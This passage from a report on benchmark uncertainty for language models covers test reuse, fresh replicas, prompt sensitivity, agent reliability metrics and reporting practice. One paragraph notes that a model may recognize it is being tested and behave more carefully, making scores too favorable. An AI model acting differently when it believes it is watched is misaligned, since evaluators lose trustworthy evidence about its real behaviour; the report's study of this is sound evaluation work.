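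That skill carries over to any multiple-choice test, so this is mostly not overfitting in the sense of doing better on one benchmark than on equally hard questions elsewhere. A fresh replica of MMLU would show the same lead and so raise no suspicion. But it would be a mistake to read the 7 points as extra knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This works for models whose weights are public, but outsiders can rarely do it with a closed model.

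Arena has this problem too. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts modeled on Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training on Arena prompts helps with similar ones.

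### Fresh copies of old tests

Theory can show how much harm reusing a test could do. To find out how much it has done in practice, researchers have built new versions of heavily used tests and run old models on them.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled pictures that researchers had used to select models for years. They matched the original data as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models. It fell less for newer models with higher original scores. If years of selection had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

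*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), discussed in the opening section, also covered CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed on either. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting would push those figures below 1. If slightly harder images caused the drops, as the paper concludes, even a careful attempt to match difficulty can miss by several points.

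Slopes above 1 call for caution because a model at 95% on an easy test has little room to improve there, so some of its progress will show only on a harder test. Still, the replicas give no sign that researchers had spent years fitting models to the quirks of one test set.

Kaggle runs prediction contests in which contestants see their scores on one part of the hidden data during the contest, and it decides the winner on another part that it uses once. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues reported that the final scores "frequently" reveal significant overfitting, citing contestants' own discussions. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to one contest and found little overfitting. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results for more than a hundred contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Their study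 is the most systematic of the three, and it should count for more than examples that people noticed because something had gone wrong.

The best-known replica of a language model benchmark is GSM1k, a 2024 set of about a thousand new grade-school math problems that researchers at Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K. They compared the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. The first version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reported accuracy drops of up to 13 points on the new problems, and a later version reported drops of up to 8. Several model families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, so some of the gap probably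 comes from memorized questions rather than from selection.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores on MATH-500 to predict scores on AIME 2025 for 90 models. Models released after the contest scored somewhat higher on it than predicted, but not significantly so (p = 0.15). This argues against a large inflation specific to AIME 2025. The comparison can't detect inflation that also affects MATH-500, since all the models came out after that test. Among the smaller models in "A Sober Look", by contrast, some gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025.

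The damage has often been far smaller than the theory allows, partly because the tests are large. ImageNet's has 50,000 photographs, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points too high, far less than the 11% to 14% drop. Also, unlike the analyst in the noise experiment, researchers mostly try changes that they expect to help in general, and many of those changes do.

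Neither reason gives much reassurance about small benchmarks. A contest with 30 problems or an agent test with 70 tasks has standard errors of several points, and a developer can try hundreds of variants in private. The good record of large image tests therefore doesn't carry over to these benchmarks. The calculation that supports trusting ImageNet results gives reason to distrust the best of many runs when applied to AIME.

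### Does it help to hide the test?

A private test set keeps the questions and answers out of training data, but developers who learn their scores can still use them to select models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the *saturation* of public and private tests among 60 language model benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score close to its apparent ceiling and no longer differ by more than the expected noise. The study rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and number of questions, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated.

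Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is little evidence for that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, the Wilson interval for the underlying rate would run from 15% to 85%. Saturation also rises only modestly with age, from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those over five, and that trend is not statistically significant on its own.

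The count of 29 depends on an unusual definition of noise. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root when they calculated standard errors, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the first and fifth models on a 10,000-question test score 90% and 88%. The usual formula puts that gap at 4.5 standard errors, but theirs treats the test as if it had 100 questions, so they would rate it as highly saturated. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% kept the same rating.

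A benchmark can saturate without models overfitting to it. The best models' scores may bunch together because developers tuned them all to the test, because the models have mastered the task, or because the remaining questions are faulty. A private set can prevent leaks even if it saturates as fast as a public one. To slow the tuning as well, its owner would have to replace questions over time, which is why Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets.

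## Do scores hold when the questions or the setting change?

Scores often fall when evaluators change the questions or the setting, in some recent tests by 10 to 25 points. It is harder to work out why they fall. The writers of a fresh replica try to keep the difficulty the same, but the tests below deliberately change something, which may make a task harder as well as less familiar.

| What changes | Example | What every rerun keeps the same |
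|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" | The exact text of the prompt |
| Content or requirements | A word problem gets new numbers, or a coding task now requires lowercase filenames | The numbers, the requirements and the starting code |
| Conditions of use | A database returns dates in another format, or a tool fails | The tools, the data formats and the absence of faults |

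Reruns therefore can't show how a score responds to any of these changes. The standard confidence interval doesn't account for them either, because it reflects only how the score would vary across new questions from the same process, in the same format and under the same conditions.

### The same task in other words

According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that superficial changes in prompt format could shift scores greatly, regardless of the problem's difficulty. In 2025 Errica and colleagues found that changing the separator or letter case could drastically alter a model's output. The effect did not seem to depend on the model's family or size.

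Changing the format affects every question at once, so the effect doesn't average out over a large benchmark. Suppose the choice of format moves a model's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and randomness in decoding gives the average of 64 runs a standard error of 0.5 points. If all 64 runs use one format, the total standard error is still about 3 points. If the evaluator spreads the same 64 runs over eight formats, the total standard error falls to 1.2 points. *Multi-prompt evaluation* reduces error in this way by averaging over several wordings or formats, with little extra work. The average describes the formats the evaluator chose, though, and someone who always uses one format needs the score for that format.

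Some format effects have little to do with the ability being tested. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports that Llama 3 8B's accuracy dropped sharply when the worked examples in a math prompt were reworded. Many of the model's answers were empty, and an empty answer is poor evidence about its arithmetic.

*TEMPER* (2026) tests whether emotional language in a math problem lowers accuracy. It runs each model once at temperature zero on the original and the emotional version, then counts the problems that only the original version got right (a) and those that only the emotional version got right (b). McNemar's test compares the two counts:

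> χ² = (a − b)² ÷ (a + b)

With 17 problems lost and 7 gained, χ² is 4.2, just over the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test treats the problems as a random sample, which is right for a claim about emotional wording in general. However, *TEMPER* assumes that temperature zero removes all variation between runs, which the rounding experiments contradict.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Some models lost much more accuracy than others on the paraphrases, and the latest models generally did modestly better than their predecessors.

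One measure of robustness divides accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording and caps the result at 1. Because of the cap, chance can push the ratio below 1 but not above it. If wording made no difference and chance gave the uncapped ratio a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score would be 0.98. Chance can therefore explain small shortfalls from 1, but not large differences between models.

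### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), the best-known study of changed content, turned 100 grade-school math questions from GSM8K into templates. It generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions. The study ran 25 models at temperature zero. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the 50 new sets. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did.

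Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also propose the much stronger hypothesis that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

Part of the evidence is the spread of scores. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points, although every set required the same reasoning. But if a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points on average. The spread shows that the model solved some templates with certain numbers and failed them with others, but occasional arithmetic slips would produce the same pattern.

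The 21 out of 25 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easier numbers than the variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* found that the originals did have smaller numbers. It reran 20 of the language models and analyzed the results using a mixed model like NIST's, with a random effect for each template. It estimated the uncertainty in each drop by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly, even before correcting for testing 20 models at once.

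It then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 scores 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores 5.4. After the analysis controlled for this, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models. The explanations differed between models. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

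This criticism weakens the general claim about reasoning more than the finding that scores fell. If the new variants had made no difference to any model, about 1 of the 20 would have crossed the 5% threshold by chance, but 8 did (although the 20 results are not fully independent, because the models share questions). With only 100 templates, the analysis could easily miss a real drop of a few points. An effect can also lose significance after a control is added either because the estimate has shrunk or because it has become less precise.

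Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result, which the reanalysis did not cover, by adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for all the models, by more than 65% for the worst affected.

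These models were bad at ignoring irrelevant information. When given eight solved examples that also contained irrelevant remarks, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The examples should have helped if the models had only been following a convention of school math, where most numbers in a problem matter. The models date from 2024, and the result can't be assumed to hold for models two years newer.

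### Close variants on current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires success across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

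The stricter measure would be lower even if the variants made no difference. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 attempts (four runs of four questions) right in 61% of families. Since the best models did much better than 61%, their failures must cluster in particular families. Visual questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

The measure combines reruns with variants, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from each. It also doesn't give a failure rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the start of a family only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

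### MaxxBench

A larger change is to alter what a task requires. In MaxxBench, published in October 2026, Lo and Lo did this for coding agents by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updating the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames, but many agents' scores fell sharply.

DeepSWE should be a good benchmark for such a test. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks were "written from scratch", and their graders check what a program does rather than look for a particular implementation. Its creators never submitted the solutions to the public projects the tasks concern, so models could not have learned them from there.

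In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that recalled hidden grading rules on another benchmark, solved 83.8% and 68.0%, respectively.

Each original task was run four times and each modified task only twice, but decoding noise is not the main problem. Even in the worst case, where every task is equally hard, the standard error from decoding is about 4.3 points for DeepSeek's 13.3-point drop and 4.0 points for Kimi's 15.8-point drop. Both drops are more than three standard errors.

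The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Suppose a model always solved or always failed each task, and success on an original task was independent of success on its modified version. The standard errors would then be 6.9 and 6.3 points, so DeepSeek's drop would be right at the usual significance threshold and Kimi's would be 2.5 standard errors. But a model that solves the original is surely more likely to solve the modified version, so the true standard errors are probably smaller and the drops are very likely real.

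### Are the changed tasks simply harder?

Qin and colleagues conclude that models may overfit to specific benchmarks, but they report no control for difficulty. A new requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, and even an agent that has never seen the original task can easily overlook an unusual requirement.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how much difficulty alone might do. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, set out to make its new benchmark harder than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter. Six models scored as follows:

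| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The average drop is 18 points, more than either model lost on MaxxBench. The design of the new test is enough to explain a large drop. The differences between models, such as SWE-2's fall from third place to last, could be due to overfitting or to differences in how well models handle large tasks.

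The simplest control for MaxxBench is a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out. That model can't have trained on the original tasks, so the drop in its score estimates how much harder the changes made them. If it fell by 12 points, familiarity could account for only about 4 points of Kimi's 16-point drop. The comparison works best with a model of similar ability, because the same increase in difficulty can lower the scores of strong and weak models by different amounts. Experienced programmers who have seen neither version could also serve as a control, but they would cost more.

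Builders of a new benchmark could write two versions of every task, publish one chosen by coin flip, and keep the other private. The published versions would be no easier on average than the private ones, so if a model later did clearly better on them, the reason would be that they had been published.

An easier check would be to run the original tests on the solutions that failed the modified task. A solution that passes them solves the old task. This doesn't prove that the model memorized the original solution, because the model may simply have missed the new requirement. The model trained before DeepSWE would also help here, by showing how often such misses occur without memorization.

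### Agents in less tidy conditions

Benchmarks usually give an agent working tools and tidy data, which its users can't always provide. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the fullest attempt to measure how agents perform without them. They summarized their study in the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), which reports results for 14 models from over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version of the study covers 15 models.

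They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. The study has twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of each task |
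| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changes of data format and rewording | Faults with a probability of 20%, altered tools and data, five paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | A language model's review of the agent's actions |

*Calibration* is good if an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is good if the agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two.

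Most models handled failing tools and reordered data well, so those two metrics hardly distinguish them. The models differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a failed tool seems the more serious problem. They also acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

Calibration and safety improved noticeably in newer models, but consistency improved little. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. With only 26 tasks, small differences on τ-bench could be due to chance. If a metric has a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, its average has a standard error of 0.08. The study also used only one agent program per benchmark.

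### Why consistency matters on its own

The study's measure of outcome consistency has a close connection to decoding variance. If p is the share of an agent's runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency is

> (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

and p(1 − p) is the decoding variance of one attempt. Five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a consistency of 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has a true consistency of 0.04, although with five runs the measured value would average 0.23, because short runs of luck look like consistency.

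The two agents have the same accuracy but aren't equally useful. The owner of the first can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person. The second might approve a refund for one customer and refuse it to another in the same situation. According to Princeton University's comment, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone who checks its work but not to act alone. Decoding variance makes an average harder to estimate, but these users need to know about it.

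Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability does not automatically make a model consistent. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. In their results, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

High consistency does not show that an agent generalizes. An agent that fails a task five times out of five is perfectly consistent, and so is one that has memorized the solution. To learn whether the agent would also process a refund from a new form, the evaluator has to change the form. The robustness metrics measure performance under such changes, but only the ones included in the test.

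A model may behave differently in a test because it is being tested. The International Network warns about cues that a model is under evaluation. If a model recognizes that the customer in a benchmark is artificial and behaves more carefully as a result, its score is accurate for tests but too favorable for real work. To measure this effect, an evaluator would have to compare the same tasks with and without the cues, but making the tasks more realistic may also change their difficulty.

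### What a drop means for ability

A drop too large to be noise shows that the old score was too high as a forecast for the changed tasks. Someone who plans to give Kimi K3.1 Pro work like MaxxBench's should expect it to solve about 68% of that work, not 84%, whether the drop comes from the model's familiarity with the old tasks or the difficulty of the new ones.

When a model scores lower on changed tasks, what this shows about its ability depends on whether those tasks are harder. If they are, both scores can accurately measure the same ability, just as a person may multiply two-digit numbers reliably but make mistakes with four-digit ones. If they are equally hard, the model's advantage on the originals comes from something that doesn't carry over. Only a control for difficulty can distinguish these cases, and neither *GSM-Symbolic* nor the MaxxBench replication had an adequate one.

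Even if familiarity caused the entire drop, the results would suggest that Kimi can program, but less well than its score on the familiar tasks implied. It still solved more than two thirds of the modified tasks, and where the new tests reject the old solution, it can't have succeeded by repeating that solution, so "no genuine reasoning" would be a strange description of the result.

A score that doesn't drop is just as limited as evidence. If a model does equally well on all 50 variants of a GSM8K question, it doesn't depend on the original names and numbers, but it may still depend on the template, which all 50 share.

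## How can a report keep the sources of uncertainty apart?

A report can give each source of uncertainty its own figure and state what the evaluator varied to get it. Rerunning the model on the same questions shows how much the score varies with new answers, and resampling the questions estimates how much it would vary with new questions. The evaluator has to vary the wording, graders or benchmarks as well to get figures for those. Leaks and faulty answer keys need separate evidence.

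### Varying several things at once

In a *crossed design*, the evaluator tests every combination of factor values. Two models, 100 questions, five prompt formats and two graders make 2,000 combinations. The evaluator can then estimate a variance for each factor and each *interaction*, such as a prompt format that helps one model and hurts another.

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a standard way to analyze these designs. Educational testers use it to estimate how much a grade depends on the student, the task and the rater. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essays graded by two human and seven AI raters, treating both tasks and raters as draws from larger pools. The analyst first decides what the scores should distinguish, which for a benchmark is the models.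 The analyst then lists the conditions, called *facets*, that could have been different without making the test worse, such as the questions, wordings or graders.

Suppose the facets are n questions and P prompts, with K runs of each combination. The error in a comparison of models is then

> error variance = (model × question) ÷ n + (model × prompt) ÷ P + (model × question × prompt) ÷ (n × P) + decoding ÷ (n × P × K)

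Each numerator is a variance. The formula leaves out difficulty that a question poses equally to every model, because it lowers all the scores alike. Only more prompts can reduce the second term, since more questions or runs leave it unchanged. An analyst making a claim about the level of a score also adds the effects that all models share.

The *generalizability coefficient* is the true variance between the things being compared, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It ranges from 0, when all the variance in the scores is error, to 1, when none of it is.

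*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through an example in which language models grade 120 short texts by language learners. The models are the raters, so they are a facet, and the scores are meant to distinguish the texts. The author simulated all 7,200 grades from known variances, so the numbers illustrate the method and do not describe real models. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). But the generalizability coefficient of a single grade was only 0.74, because another acceptable model or prompt would have ranked the texts differently.

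| Prompts × models × runs | Grades per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four grades from two models and two prompts are much better than five reruns of one model with one prompt. Disagreement between models about which texts were better was the largest source of error, at 9.5% of total variance, compared with 6.7% for run-to-run variation. An evaluator can estimate these variances in a small pilot and use the formula to decide how to allocate the rest of the budget.

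In some measurements, adding questions hardly helps. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a score computed from a model's internal activity while it reads a question inside some surrounding text, called a wrapper. Only 0.8% of the variance in the score came from differences between models, and the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. The analysis must also match the design. The 36 wrappers came from crossing two sets of six, and treating them as 36 separate draws gave a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, when the correct value was 0.257.

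The number of effects to estimate grows quickly as factors are added to a crossed design. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed five factors, including the person, the language model, the prompt template and the answer format, which gives 31 effects. With one observation for each combination, the analysis can't separate the interaction among all five factors from random noise. Running each combination more than once would make this possible.

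A crossed design can't detect an error that is the same in every condition. In the simulated grading example, all the language models were set up to prefer longer texts. Their average grade still correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters, and the models agreed with the humans at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. The preference also raised the generalizability coefficient, because it made the grades of longer and shorter texts differ more consistently. It became visible only when the gap between the models' and humans' grades was compared with the length of each text.

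### Languages and benchmarks as draws

*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) applies the same idea to multilingual tests. It splits the variance of a score into parts due to the choice of languages, the choice of questions within a language, and the seed. In one experiment, four models answered reading questions in 12 languages, five times each. For the model aya-expanse-8B, the standard deviation was 12.0 points between languages, about 1.2 from resampling the questions, and about 0.8 from generating new answers.

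From these figures, the standard error of the model's 12-language average is about 0.4 points if only those 12 languages are of interest, and about 3.5 points if they stand for languages in general. The larger figure is rough because the 12 languages, like most benchmarks' questions, weren't drawn at random, but the smaller one clearly doesn't support a claim about untested languages.

The choice of languages can also change which comparisons are significant. In a second experiment, Sälevä and colleagues used 61 datasets to compare six trained systems that find names in text. With the datasets held fixed, 13 of the 15 pairs of systems differed by more than two standard errors. When the simulation drew only 10 of the datasets each time, 8 pairs did. Some of the drop comes from having fewer datasets, but a user who needs a system for a handful of languages has similarly few relevant datasets.

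*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) treats whole benchmarks as imperfect measurements of a few underlying abilities. In its statistical model, a language model's size helps predict its abilities, and those abilities predict its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than an existing method that ignores measurement error. Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks can together give a good estimate because their individual problems average out. This works when the problems are unrelated, but if a developer has trained on many public benchmarks, the errors push scores in the same direction and don't average out.

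### HiBayES and small groups of tasks

Evaluations of agents often have only a few tasks in each subject, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. HiBayES is a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It fits a Bayesian model related to the mixed models in NIST AI 800-3, with separate levels for attempts, questions, subdomains and domains, each nested within the next.

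The main benefit is *partial pooling*, in which each group's estimate borrows information from the others. Suppose an agent solves 7 of 8 cybersecurity tasks, or 87.5%. Its average across domains is 60%, and its true success rates in different domains have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average. A score on 8 tasks has a standard error of about 17 points, so it deserves less weight than the general average:

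> weight on the domain's own score = 10² ÷ (10² + 17.3²) = 0.25

The estimate is a quarter of 87.5% plus three quarters of 60%, or 67%. If the agent had solved 70 of 80 tasks, the weight would be 0.77 and the estimate 81%. Partial pooling makes estimates steadier, but if the agent really is exceptionally good at cybersecurity, a safety test that uses pooling will understate a dangerous ability until testers collect more data.

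The output is a range of plausible success rates with a probability for each. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety threshold at 25%. A model that scores 24.9% isn't meaningfully safer than one that scores 25.1%, so they argue for basing decisions on the probability that the true rate is above the threshold.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On an agent benchmark, the models' estimates of the effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap's when the amount of data varied. The paper says evaluators still rarely use these models. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray extend the approach to tests where nobody has labeled which prompts belong together, by grouping prompts with similar meanings.

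### Evidence about systematic error

Contamination checks, fresh replicas and sequestered questions (questions that developers can't see) each add something different to a report.

After a contamination check, a report can state, for example, that "the model recited 5% of the questions", along with the matching rule and what that rule would miss. The evaluator can then recalculate the score without credit for those questions, as the Anti-Hack score does. With a fresh replica, the report can give the gap in points between the scores on the original and new questions, with its own standard error. This gap includes the effect of leaks that no check found and any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

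NIST's AITE program is meant to prevent leaks by keeping test questions secret. Data owners submit an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the program launched with three tests and the results of one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST plans to reach hundreds of tests and promises to publish measures of uncertainty beside the scores.

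A sequestered test can show how much a public score is inflated only if it has a public counterpart of equal difficulty. For now, AITE is useful mainly as infrastructure, and its results are weak evidence about the math and coding scores of leading language models. NIST's *FAQs* caution that results on AITE's few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

### Tying the words to the evidence

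Separate figures help little if the headline claim ignores them. The main official guidance on such claims is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which is voluntary. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Princeton University's comment describes three of the practices on reporting. Practice 3.1 distinguishes the variation due to sampling new answers from the variation that would come from sampling new questions. It also includes the caveat that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task's environment, which can cause random or systematic variation. The suggested steps are to publish results for individual questions in Practice 3.2 and to qualify claims in Practice 3.3. The Princeton researchers want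 Practice 3.3 to go further, and ask NIST to warn that a single run doesn't establish reliable capability and that higher accuracy doesn't imply higher reliability.

NIST released the document as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July guidance on the draft, and that guidance tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run the test. An evaluator who has already defined the ability as "answering graduate-level science questions" can't easily call it "scientific reasoning" after seeing a good score.

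An evaluator can check any claim, such as the ContestMath-30 sentence in the opening section, word by word. The words "however the user phrases them", for example, need a test with several wordings. The evaluator should remove any word that no experiment supports.

### One table, filled in

Suppose the developer of Model Y reports a score of 80.0% on 400 public questions, averaged over 8 runs with one prompt format. An evaluator then tests five formats, including the developer's, and has writers prepare 300 new questions to match the public ones. The new questions use the developer's format.

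| Source of uncertainty | What the evaluator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Main score* | *400 public questions, 8 runs* | *80.0%* |
| New answers | Compared the 8 runs | Standard error 0.3 |
| New answers and new questions from the same source | Treated the 400 questions as random draws | Standard error 1.8 |
| Prompt format | Tried five formats on the public questions | 77% to 82% |
| Fresh questions | Tested 300 matched questions | 73.0%, standard error 2.3 |
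| Public score minus fresh score | Subtracted | 7.0 points, standard error 2.9 |
| Faulty questions or grading | Nothing | Not measured |
| Use outside the test | Nothing | Not measured |

The standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 2.3²), because the two sets contain different questions and their random errors are independent. The gap is 2.4 times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 12.7 points. The table reports a range for the formats instead of a standard error, because the evaluator chose the five formats deliberately and they may not represent the formats people use. The last two rows list what nobody tested.

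The table supports this claim:

> With the developer's prompt format, Model Y averaged 80.0% on 400 public questions and 73.0% on 300 new questions written to match them. The gap of 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.7) is unlikely to be due entirely to chance in the answers and in the choice of questions.

A prediction of the model's score on new questions of this kind should therefore start from 73%, with a margin of about 4.5 points.

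These results do not support the claim that "Model Y solves 80% of such problems, plus or minus 0.6". The 0.6 is the 95% margin for new answers to the same 400 questions. The margin that allows for new questions is 3.5 points. Even that margin assumes the model has no special advantage on the public set, and the results on the fresh questions are good reason to doubt this.

The gap also doesn't support the claim "Contamination inflated Model Y's score by 7 points". The fresh questions may be harder, or the developer may have picked this version of the model because of its high public score. The gap itself is uncertain by almost 6 points in either direction.

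### Cost, assumptions and secrecy

Measuring each source separately requires more answers, but evaluators can offset much of the increase by doing fewer reruns. With 2 runs instead of 8, the decoding standard error on the public questions would double to 0.6, but the total standard error would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9. This would save 2,400 answers, enough for one run with each of the other four formats (1,600 answers) and two runs on the 300 fresh questions (600 answers).

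Good fresh questions are harder to pay for, especially when each one is a software project that takes an expert days to prepare. The International Network says that whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice is still an open research question. An evaluator who can't afford fresh questions can still include that row in the report and mark it "not measured".

Crossed designs and hierarchical models also depend on assumptions, and a few conditions give little information about the population they come from. In the simulated grading example, the estimated variance in grading severity across models was 0.077, but with only three models, its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The example's author recommends six to ten prompt wordings, since those are easy to write, and suggests limiting the claim to the models tested when few are available. HiBayES also requires the analyst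 to choose *priors*, or starting assumptions about each quantity, which can affect the answer when there is little data.

Model Y's table avoids most of these problems because it uses only averages, standard errors and a range. Evaluators who fit a more elaborate model should publish the marks for each question so that others can check whether the conclusion changes under different assumptions. Arawjo raises a more basic doubt about all such methods, asking whether people would ignore uncertainty when making decisions even if the statistics were well calibrated.

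A more serious objection is that outsiders can't inspect questions that are kept private. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination, but it also tells evaluators to inspect the questions where possible. Engineers could find the unstated function name in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests. On a private benchmark, the same flaw would have lowered scores without anyone outside knowing why.

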